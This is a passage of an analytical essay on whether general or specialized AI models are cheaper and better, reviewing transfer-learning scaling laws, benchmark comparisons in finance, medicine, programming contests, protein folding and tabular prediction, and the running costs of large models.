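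How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in games. Soon after a model first reaches a given score, the cost of achieving that score falls 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year in the price of a given level of performance.

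These figures are all prices for using a model, but the objection to sharing depends on a fall in the cost of training one. A developer can lower its price without making training cheaper, by accepting less profit, using faster chips or serving more requests at once. It can even spend more on training to produce a small model that costs less to run.

Nils H. Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors' money may be subsidizing the low prices. Anthropic, at least, does not seem to be selling its answers for less than they cost to produce. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3bn, more than five times what it spent on computing to serve customers, according to Downing's figures. Another reader pointed out that completing real work also involves failed attempts and human checking, and the cost of these probably falls more slowly than the cost of passing a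 benchmark.

The worked example shows why it matters which cost falls. Each row below changes the original costs as described, and the last column assumes 20 tasks.

| What becomes ten times cheaper | Tasks needed for the general model to be cheaper, ignoring running costs | Calls per task at which narrow models become cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 20 billion |
| Running either kind of model | 15 | 200 billion |
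| All training and adaptation | 15 | 2 billion |
| All training, adaptation and running | 15 | 20 billion |
| Training narrow models only | 401 | Narrow models are always cheaper |

A fall in running costs alone, which is closest to what Roodman and Bye measured, helps the general model. It reduces the extra cost of using that model from $2 to 20 cents per thousand calls, so narrow models need far more use to recover their training costs. If all training becomes cheaper, narrow models become worthwhile at a lower volume. If every cost falls equally, only the total bill changes. The objection is strongest if narrow training becomes cheaper while general training does not.

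As training gets cheaper, leading developers tend to spend the savings on making the next model more capable, so the cost of the newest general model can rise even as the cost of matching last year's falls. A task of fixed difficulty, such as sorting invoices, does not get harder each year, so a modest company may eventually be able to afford to train its own system for it. But the company would not need the newest general model for that task either, because last year's would do, and that has become cheaper too. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) makes the related point that leading models keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Epoch AI's review of 2025 reported that the best openly available models that run on a consumer graphics card were only a year or less behind the leaders.

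A company that can download such a model doesn't have to pay for its pretraining. Suppose adapting it costs $10m, as before, and training a narrow model now costs $15m. With the original running costs, the general model is cheaper up to 2.5 billion calls per task, compared with 70 billion when a narrow model cost $150m. It can save at most $5m per task, and a company might well give up that saving for a system that is faster or easier to test. In fields such as computer security, where attackers improve along with the defenses, last year's ability may not be good enough, and a developer of narrow models would also have to keep up with the leading models.

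## Whether training on one task helps with another

Two tasks can share the cost of chips and experiments even if a model learns nothing about one from the other. Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance on another. Positive transfer can save additional money, because a model that has learned one task needs less data or computing to learn the next. If transfer is negative, the model needs more data or computing, or ends up worse. Researchers often call negative transfer "interference", especially when a model trains on both tasks at once.

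The worked example assumes a lot of positive transfer. Adapting the general model costs $10m per task, against $150m to train a narrow one, which is possible only if the general model learned most of what each task requires during pretraining. If it had learned nothing useful, adaptation would also cost $150m per task, and 20 tasks would cost $5,000m with the general model and $3,000m with narrow ones. For the general model to save money across 20 tasks, transfer has to cut the cost of learning each task by more than two-thirds, to below $50m, even ignoring running costs.

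### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch, while others had first trained on ordinary text. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a model of the same size, starting from scratch, would have needed to predict Python as well as the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

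D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters in the model, which are the internal values that training adjusts. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

By the formula, if a developer has a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, pretraining on text is equivalent to about 250 million more characters of Python, or 250 times what the developer has. With 10 million characters, it is equivalent to about 380 million more, or 38 times. With the original million characters and a model ten times larger, the figure rises to 600 million. Pretraining therefore helps larger models more, and the tasks with the least data of their own gain the most in proportion to that data.

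Related training data helps more. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the value of pretraining in the first case rose to about 870 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues still thought the gain from other languages was modest, and advised training entirely on the data of interest when there is enough of it. Their compute comparisons also leave out the compute used for pretraining, which is reasonable for a company that can use an existing model but not for one deciding whether to build it.

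*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead predicted a model's error directly from the number of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data. This may be more practical for developers, who can use it to compare the price of more pretraining with the price of more fine-tuning examples.

Neither approach gives a rate of transfer that holds for every pair of tasks. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python as the target, and were unsure whether other pairs would follow the same kind of formula or whether it would hold for reinforcement learning. Their figures don't show whether practice in mathematics improves legal reasoning. Transfer would be especially valuable in robotics, where real practice is expensive. Hernandez and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with the help of simulated practice. One could measure transfer between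 robot bodies in the same way, by estimating how many hours of practice on a new robot can be replaced by data from an old one. The answer would probably depend on how similarly the two robots move.

### Transfer between languages

Human languages offer a better test of breadth, because researchers can compare many pairs in the same way. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, they noted how well a model predicted the target language after training on 42 billion tokens of it. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.) They then asked how many tokens a bilingual model, with half its data in each language, needed to do equally well:

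transfer score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs / 42 billion)

A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens scores zero. It was trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language, as many as the monolingual model, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. At this score, training one bilingual model also saves no tokens, since two separate models would use 84 billion in total. A bilingual model that needs only 63 billion tokens scores 0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

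Related languages often helped each other, as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese did. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so languages in a typical pair interfered with each other. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so any single score is less certain than the overall pattern.

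These results look much worse for generality than the Python ones, probably because of the amount of data. A model trained on only a million characters of Python can gain a lot from related data, while a model with tens of billions of tokens in its target language has less to gain and still uses some of its capacity on the second language. English, which has the most data, needed the largest increase in compute for multilingual training and helped other languages more than they helped it. Languages with little data don't always benefit, however. Urdu and Pashto, which have relatively little text online, showed strong interference with every other language in the comparison.

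If the same holds for commercial tasks, transfer helps most with the many small tasks that could never earn enough to cover the cost of their own training data. A company with one large, profitable task and plenty of data for it has less reason to add other tasks to improve performance on that one.

### Text, speech and images

Kinds of data can differ more than languages do. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and descriptions of molecules. In their terms, two kinds of data compete if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models of the same size, each trained on one kind. If the shared model does better, there is synergy. They fitted this law to the shared model's loss, which is its prediction error:

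shared loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent the competition between them, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the amount of data D grow. The constants differ from those in the Python formula and from one pair of data types to another. In a small model, the competition can outweigh C. Past a certain size, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call the competition barrier, C is larger and the two kinds of data help each other.

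For speech and text, the researchers predicted that reaching the barrier would take the least compute with a model of about 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. They then trained models of three sizes, and the largest, with 30 billion parameters, crossed it. The prediction was impressive, but it covered only one pair of data types.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so one model trained on both kinds of data takes about as much compute as two models of the same size trained separately. The developer saves on training only beyond the barrier, although at the barrier it already has one model to maintain instead of two.

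Later work has been less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 experiments with text, images and audio in models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. Training on other kinds of data takes up part of the model's capacity, and it can also make each example of the target data less useful. The loss of capacity appeared for all three kinds of data. Text and images also made each other's data less useful, while audio had no reliable effect on the usefulness of either.

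Under the 2026 law, both penalties shrink as the model and its training data grow. But with the values fitted for text and images, the shared model approaches the performance of separate models but never exceeds it.

Suppose a developer trains on ten text tokens for every image token. According to the fitted law, the shared model handles text as well as a separate model with 96% of its parameters and 95% of the text. It handles images only as well as a separate model with 46% of its parameters and 59% of the images. Training those two smaller models would take about 15% less compute than training the shared one, so combining text and images would be a slight diseconomy of scope if only pretraining compute is counted.

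A company might still want the shared model, because the average for images combines two opposite effects. Training on text helped the models understand images but interfered with generating them. A chatbot that explains photographs benefits from the first effect, and the company can leave image generation to a separate model. Khandelwal and colleagues also expect the exact values to change with the model's design and how it converts images and sound into tokens.

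### The generalist advantage theorem

In these experiments, different kinds of data compete for a model's limited capacity. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) analyzes the case where capacity is sufficient. A model "merges" two situations if it predicts the same text in both, as a legal model might for two unfamiliar drugs. The paper proves that a model's excess loss, its prediction error above the unavoidable minimum, is zero only if the model merges no situations that its training tasks distinguish.

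The "generalist advantage" theorem assumes a generalist with zero excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks. Excess loss can't be negative, so an average of zero means the generalist has zero excess loss on every task. A specialist may treat different situations as the same because its own task never requires it to tell them apart. If another task does require this, the specialist makes avoidable errors on that task. The generalist therefore does better on any mixture of tasks in which such cases occur.

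The theorem proves less than its name suggests. On the specialist's own task, the generalist is only guaranteed to match the best possible specialist, so a customer who needs only that task gains nothing. The theorem also does not specify how much data or computing is needed to reach zero excess loss. It supports the weaker half of the second premise, that breadth need not harm performance, but it does not show that tasks help each other.

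Even that depends on the assumption that some available model can make every distinction the tasks require. Dalla Riva shows that if every available model has to merge at least one pair of situations that the tasks distinguish, none can reach zero excess loss. A generalist with limited capacity has to give up some distinctions, while a specialist of the same size can use all its capacity for the ones its own task needs.

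Another of the paper's results helps explain which distinctions a generalist would lose. Under a penalty for complexity, a distinction is worth keeping only if it improves prediction by more than the penalty it adds. Suppose a distinction between two kinds of contract adds a penalty of 0.035 and improves legal predictions by 0.10. A legal specialist should keep it. A generalist trained equally on 20 tasks, of which only law uses the distinction, should drop it because the average improvement is 0.005. If eight of the tasks each improved by 0.10, the average improvement would be 0.04 and the generalist should keep it. Real training does not apply exactly this penalty, but the example shows how a model that does well on average could do poorly in a rare specialty.

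The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of every distinction it has learned, and that all tasks use the same fixed model. It therefore doesn't cover fine-tuning a separate copy for each task, as in the worked example. Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on very small models. In one experiment, models trained on Lisp programs with the brackets removed could not tell correct bracketing from scrambled bracketing. When a tenth of the bracketed code kept its brackets, they could, even though no programs were labeled as correct. Ordinary prediction can thus teach a structural rule that nobody set as a task, though learning to match brackets is very different from learning to reason better about law.

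### What decides whether tasks help each other

One task can help with another only if they share some structure. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) studies puzzles that share none. Solving each puzzle means determining whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string is odd or even, and the positions differ between puzzles. In the paper's mathematical model, progress on a puzzle depends only on examples of that puzzle, so training on unrelated tasks together saves no data. When capacity is limited, the model learns the most common puzzles and not the rare ones. After being adjusted to match a small neural network learning one puzzle, the model predicted when such a network would learn each of five.

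Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, instead assume that skills rest on shared concepts and that advanced skills also require simpler ones. A concept learned for one skill can then serve several others, which is one way a narrow skill could come to depend on broad training. This is a possible mechanism for positive transfer, but the theory does not measure how often real tasks work this way. The language results suggest that tasks vary a great deal in this respect.

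More capacity reduces interference. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages did less harm in larger models. But some kinds of data need more capacity than others. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that when text makes up a tenth of the training data, it gets the use of about 66% of the model's parameters, while audio with the same share gets only 19%. Making the model larger to compensate usually raises both training and running costs.

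The mixture of training data matters as well as the amount. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add the digit in a picture to the digit in a recording. The networks learned this only from examples that paired a picture with a recording, and extra unpaired pictures or recordings never helped. The networks made no progress on the task until they had about 2,900 pairs and had seen them often enough. A company can't assume that a model trained on medical scans and medical records will be able to combine them unless the training data also includes scans matched to records.

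The order of training also changed the result. Mixing the pairs in throughout training reduced the error on the addition question four times as much as saving them for the end. When the pairs came first, the networks learned to add the digits but forgot how by the end of training.

Pretraining can make a model perform worse than if it had been trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with plenty of Python data, their smallest models did better when trained on Python alone than when trained on text first. They called this "ossification" because the earlier training seemed to leave the model unable to adapt fully. They did not try to fix it with different training settings, and they thought large models might behave differently.

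Training a finished model on a new task can also make it worse at tasks it could already do. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text-only model on a mix of text, images and audio. When text made up 20% of the new data, the model's error on text rose sharply and did not settle. This did not happen when text made up 80%. A developer that extends an existing model may therefore have to devote much of the extra training to tasks the model could already do.

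## General and specialized systems compared on the same tasks

The transfer experiments compared models trained in similar ways on different data, but a company usually has to choose between finished systems, which differ in size, age, training budget and access to tools as well as in breadth. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* tested medical and general models and found that the medical models, apart from MedGemma-27B, did no better than several of the general ones. According to the paper, this doesn't show that medical training is useless, because the models also came from different generations and had different amounts of training.

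In most comparisons, a general model may win because its developer spent more on it, not because breadth made it better. That would spoil the comparison as a scientific test of breadth. It matters less to the argument that cost favors generality, because a developer that can sell one model for many tasks can afford to spend more on it than a developer that sells to one profession.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

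In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg published BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on financial and general text. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) reports that it was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-3 on financial tasks but less useful for other work. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4, a general model, and with small models each trained for one task.

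| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying relations between named parties | 46.9 | Not reported | 56.3 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

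The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores, which fall when a model misses something or reports something that is not there.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names, and Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. But the small models beat BloombergGPT on every task where both have a score, and they beat GPT-4 by 9 to 26 points on three of the four labeling tasks. GPT-4's clearest win was on the questions about financial accounts, which require several steps of arithmetic.

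The small models had an advantage because they had trained on many examples of the task, while GPT-4's prompt included at most 20. But their scores could drop sharply when the training text differed from the test text. The model that scored 82.7 at finding names had trained on financial agreements similar to those in the test. When it was trained on general text instead, it scored 17.2, far below GPT-4.

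In medicine, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's general model PaLM 2 fine-tuned on medical material. The researchers improved GPT-4's instructions without changing the model. For each exam question, their program found similar questions with known answers and showed them to GPT-4, along with explanations that GPT-4 had written earlier. It then asked the question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and took the most consistent answer.

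With this method, GPT-4 scored highest on all nine sets of medical questions. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored above 90% and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialized system. Nori and colleagues held back a fifth of each set until the end to check that they had not fitted the method to particular questions, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that fifth than on the rest. This check does not rule out that some of the questions were in GPT-4's pretraining data. The two systems also had different base models, so the result does not show how medical fine-tuning would have affected GPT-4. Nori and colleagues note that medical pretraining gave a clear advantage among the much smaller models of a few years earlier.

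### Programming contests and mathematics

A comparison by OpenAI comes closer to separating the effect of specialization from the effect of a better model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) starts with o1, a general reasoning model rated 1673 on the contest website CodeForces. OpenAI trained a copy of o1 further on programming, which raised the rating to 1807. Engineers then added a contest procedure that generated thousands of solutions, tested them and chose which to submit. The complete system, o1-ioi, reached 2214.

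OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2724 without the hand-built procedure. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 and o3 scored 396, enough for a gold medal. Both kept to the limit of 50 submissions per problem. During training, o3 had learned some of the techniques the engineers had built by hand, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

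OpenAI trained o3 with considerably more compute than o1, so these results do not show that generality made o3 better. Specialization clearly helped o1, but the next general model overtook the specialized version within months. A company that specializes a model may have to repeat the work with every new generation to stay ahead.

In contest mathematics, an adapted general model scored higher than specialized systems had a year earlier. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language, and AlphaGeometry 2, which does only geometry, together scored 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Google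 had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning and access to a collection of worked solutions, so it was not purely general.

Specialized systems have since retaken the lead in programming contests, although they depend heavily on general models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) reports a gold-medal score at the 2025 IOI, using OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b and a procedure for generating and choosing solutions. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general model from the chip company NVIDIA on contest problems. They ran it during the 2026 IOI, unofficially but under the contestants' time and submission limits, and it scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best human contestant.

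That run used up to 760 advanced chips and as many as 1,000 candidate solutions for each problem in the final round. With one attempt at each of the 2025 problems, the specialized model earned 59.4% of the points. GLM-5.2, a general model that had written the worked examples the specialized model learned from, earned 66.0%. Ficek and colleagues do not report a run of GLM-5.2 with their full contest procedure, so it is unclear how much of the win came from specialization.

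Their results for a smaller model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, are easier to interpret. Specialized training raised its share of the points from 21.7% to 48.5%. That put it ahead of the larger NVIDIA model before specialization, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time and scored 45.5%.

### The dispute over medical assistants

By 2026, researchers publicly disagreed about whether general or specialized AI performed better in medicine. Two studies that appeared in the same month reached opposite results on OpenEvidence, a specialized assistant that many American doctors use. A team at the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported in *Nature Medicine* that general models outperformed it, and Dennstädt gives the study's figures in *Medicine*. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence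 outperformed the general models.

| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Source of the doctors' questions | A GPT system at NYU Langone | OpenEvidence |
| Questions from doctors | 100 | 620 |
| Doctors who graded answers | 12 | 149 |
| Method | Scored each answer from 1 to 4 | Compared two answers at a time |
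| Result | General models 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 | OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 25 percentage points |

The 25 points are the share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won minus the share it lost. In both studies, the graders did not know which system had written each answer.

Each kind of system did better on questions from its own users. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may bring different questions to the two kinds of tool, so both results could be right. Their study has a further problem, because OpenEvidence ran the survey and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed it. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the NYU study's peer reviewers worried that general models had seen the answers to its two standard tests during training, so the team added the doctors' questions. OpenEvidence also alleged that the NYU study had an undisclosed conflict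 of interest. The NYU team stands by its results and says it disclosed all relevant interests.

The studies' results conflict even on HealthBench, a published set of medical questions that both used. In the NYU study, a panel of AI models graded the answers, and GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 while OpenEvidence scored 62.6. In the study by Feng and colleagues, doctors preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14 percentage points. AI grading may explain part of the difference, since Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 favored its own answers as a judge. But the AI judges in their study generally picked the same best system as the doctors.

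Neither result provides much evidence about base models. OpenEvidence does not disclose how its system works, and Feng and colleagues credit its success to engineering and customization for doctors. A company could do much of that work on top of a general model. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 language models directly, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model. Google's medical model, MedGemma 27B, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%.

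### Where specialized systems lead

General chat models are almost useless at predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Gemini 4, to write out the positions of a protein's atoms without tools. They measured the results with the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The chat models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22 on three sets of proteins, compared with about 0.14 for randomly generated chains and between 0.75 and 0.90 for ESMFold, a specialized model.

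Text about proteins is plentiful, but little of it helps a model learn to calculate atomic positions. A general model can learn to do this with the help of specialized components. Liu and colleagues connected the chat model Qwen3.5-9B to two of them, one that reads protein sequences and one that produces structures. The combined system scored between 0.67 and 0.91 on the same proteins, but it was no more accurate than a similar system without the chat model, and it was worse on long proteins. Training on proteins also reduced Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%.

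In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) had more success with a different chat model, Qwen3-8B. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained about 700 million additional ones. Their model scored 0.840 on a standard set of 334 proteins, compared with 0.832 for SimpleFold, a specialized model with 700 million parameters. SimpleFold was better on fine detail and on two other test sets. A version of RumiFold trained only to fold proteins scored 0.846, so the ability to answer questions in words reduced accuracy only slightly. RumiFold still relies on a specialized model to read the sequence, and it is less accurate than OpenDDE, a specialized system that also uses the sequences of related proteins. Liu and colleagues report a score of 0.938 for OpenDDE on the same set.

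Specialized models also lead in tabular prediction, which means filling in a missing column of a table, such as whether each customer will cancel a subscription. The standard method has been to build a new model for every table. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model with 400 million parameters on artificial tables. It can predict on a new table without further training, and on 51 real datasets it beat automated systems that tune a model to each one. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduces a newer table model that beats TabFM in a tenth of the time. The paper reports that the ten best methods on the same benchmark are all table models or automated tuning systems, with no chat model among them.

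These table models cannot write a sentence, but the same model can serve a bank, a shop and a hospital. They have outperformed models built for one table at a time, which is evidence for economies of scope, although only among tasks with the same form of data.

Very small specialized models can outperform larger ones at routine sorting. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested ways to direct patients' requests to the right service. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the hospital's own records, beat the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because neither larger model had been trained on those records. HuatuoGPT-II's medical training nevertheless did not make up for its lack of training on how this hospital sorts requests.

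General and specialized models perform more similarly on medical images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma, which Google adapted from its general Gemma 3 models, beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. MedGemma was only slightly worse than Gemma models of the same size on general tests. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) also found that specialized models often do better on the types of image they were trained on. But general models given a little training on the task often matched or beat specialized models without that training.

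### The case for specialization

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AI research should stop treating generality as its goal. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new.

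Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with the same limited capacity, data and computing, a system specialized for one task should beat a general system at that task, unless learning other tasks helps with it. Better methods do not remove this advantage, because developers can use them to improve specialized systems too. Some of the largest general models already send each input to a different subset of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as specialization inside a single model. Their main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and they think a system for that task should be separate from one that does household chores.

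The protein results support Goldfeder and colleagues, and so does the improvement OpenAI and NVIDIA got from specializing models for programming. Their theoretical argument is less convincing. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Most possible problems are meaningless patterns that nobody wants solved. The tasks companies pay for are a tiny fraction of possible problems, and many share language, logic and facts about the world. The theorem does not prevent one model from being the best at all of those tasks.

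The assumption that competing models have equal resources is also doubtful in a market. A specialized model can be the best use of a fixed budget and still lose to a general model with a much larger budget.

Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend that systems first learn generic knowledge from unlabeled data and then specialize. Developers already do something similar when they make specialized products from general base models, so the researchers' case is stronger against general deployed systems than against general base models.

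### General models that use specialized tools

One reply to the example of proteins and laundry is that a general model can call AlphaFold 3 and explain the result to the user, without having to fold the protein itself. Goldfeder and colleagues would not object, since they also want developers to combine specialized systems when a job requires several.

General models can also improve specialized tools. Kong and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash suggest new columns to calculate from each table before TabFM made its predictions. With these columns and some further refinements, TabFM ranked in the top two on their benchmark.

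However, calling a tool may lose information. Lu and colleagues argue that a chat model which receives only a text summary of a protein's structure cannot reason about it as well as one that has learned to fold proteins. In a related test, they asked models to predict what proteins do. RumiFold scored 0.683 out of 1. The same chat model scored 0.638 when it was given the internal calculations of a specialized folding model, which contain far more information than a summary. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a general model can sometimes benefit more from learning a specialized skill than from using a specialized model's output.

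The company also has to pay for any tools the general model uses. Suppose that in the worked example the general model cannot do five of the 20 tasks and must call narrow models for them. Ignoring running costs, the company pays $2,000m for the general model, $150m to adapt it to 15 tasks and $750m for five narrow models. The total is $2,900m, against $3,000m for narrow models alone, so the saving falls from $800m to $100m. With six such tasks the total would be $3,040m, so using only narrow models would be cheaper. If the company can rent the tools from a supplier that spreads their cost across many customers, the general model could need more of them and still be the cheaper choice.

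### How developers organize their own models

Developers know their own costs, so the way they divide tasks among models is indirect evidence of how much they save by using one model for several tasks. OpenAI used to offer its reasoning models, o1 and o3, separately from GPT-4o, its general chat model. In August 2025 it replaced both lines in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users saw a single product, but at first it combined a fast model and a reasoning model, with software that chose between them.

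NVIDIA trained a version of its larger model to specialize in reasoning, then used it as a teacher to pass those skills on to the general version. Ficek and colleagues later built their contest model from the teacher. NVIDIA evidently found it worthwhile to train a specialist first in order to improve a general product.

Google keeps its protein and video models separate from Gemini and offers MedGemma alongside its general models. Developers therefore seem more willing to merge chat, reasoning and programming, which all use mostly text for input and output, than skills that involve different kinds of data. This fits the experiments on transfer, but cost may not be the only reason. A single product is easier to explain to customers, and separate research teams may prefer to keep separate models.

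### Which tasks favor which kind of system

The kind of data a task uses is the best guide to whether a general or specialized system will perform better. General models do well on tasks that resemble what people write, such as answering medical questions or solving programming problems. They do badly at predicting protein structure, where the answer is a set of coordinates, a kind of data their training hardly covers.

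A small model can learn to sort text such as headlines or hospital requests into fixed categories if it has enough examples. General models have the advantage when a task requires several steps or combines different kinds of knowledge. *PsychiatryBench* found both patterns in psychiatry. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at distinguishing specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on writing treatment plans and 87.7% on answering linked questions, while the best general models scored about 96% on such tasks. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research and education center, told Spichak that he similarly uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

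Model size also affects whether specialization is worthwhile. It often is when the choice is between small models, as the NVIDIA results show. But when a company can use the largest general models, a specialized model has to make up for a much smaller training budget.

Hasan and colleagues expect specialized systems to be favored for high-stakes work within one field, and general models for broad work where mistakes matter less. The medical results give little support to this division. A hospital values accuracy more when the stakes are high, but the stakes do not determine which system is more accurate.

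## The extra cost of running a general model

When a general system and a narrow one both do a job well enough, a company can choose the cheaper one, and most of the cost of a heavily used system comes from running it. The third premise of the argument for generality is that sharing one model saves more than the extra cost of running it where a narrower model would do. But much of that extra cost comes from the model's size, and a general model need not be large.

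### Why larger models cost more per call

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a standard model uses all its parameters for every token. Doubling the number of parameters therefore roughly doubles the arithmetic that uses them. The model also has to compare each new token with the earlier ones, so long documents require more arithmetic. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, calculate both amounts for Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model. Each token takes about 1.72 billion multiplications for the parameters and, after 16,000 tokens of earlier text, another 1.88 billion for the comparisons.

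The multiplications account for little of the energy a model uses. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran the model for one user on an NVIDIA B300, a data center chip, each token took 1,120 times as much energy as its arithmetic required. Some of the excess came from layers of software, and the rest came from moving data, because the chip has to fetch the parameters and its stored record of the conversation from memory for every token. A larger model has more parameters to fetch, and a very large one has to run on several chips that exchange data.

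Operators reduce this waste by batching, or serving many users at once so that each fetch helps write a token for each of them. With 16 users, energy per token fell by about two-thirds, but each user waited three times as long for a token. A general model that handles 20 tasks benefits more from batching than a narrow model with little traffic, because it can fill its batches more easily.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which is designing a chip for small models and has not yet manufactured it. Their measurements of the NVIDIA chip do not depend on that design.

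A hard narrow task may need a large model, while a small general model can answer easy questions on almost any subject. OpenAI sells general models of both sizes. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20, which makes Luna 25 times cheaper. These prices include profit, so the gap in costs may differ. A fair test of a narrow system compares it with the smallest general model that does the task well enough.

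### How developers narrow the gap

In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters form groups called experts, and a small component chooses a few experts for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion per token. *LLMRank* (2025) lists the cost of running several older models on the same tests. Mixtral cost 25% to 32% less than Yi-34B, a standard model with 34 billion parameters, on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test.

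This design does not reduce the memory a model needs, because the next token may require any of the experts. The operator still needs enough chips to hold them all, and enough users to keep those chips busy.

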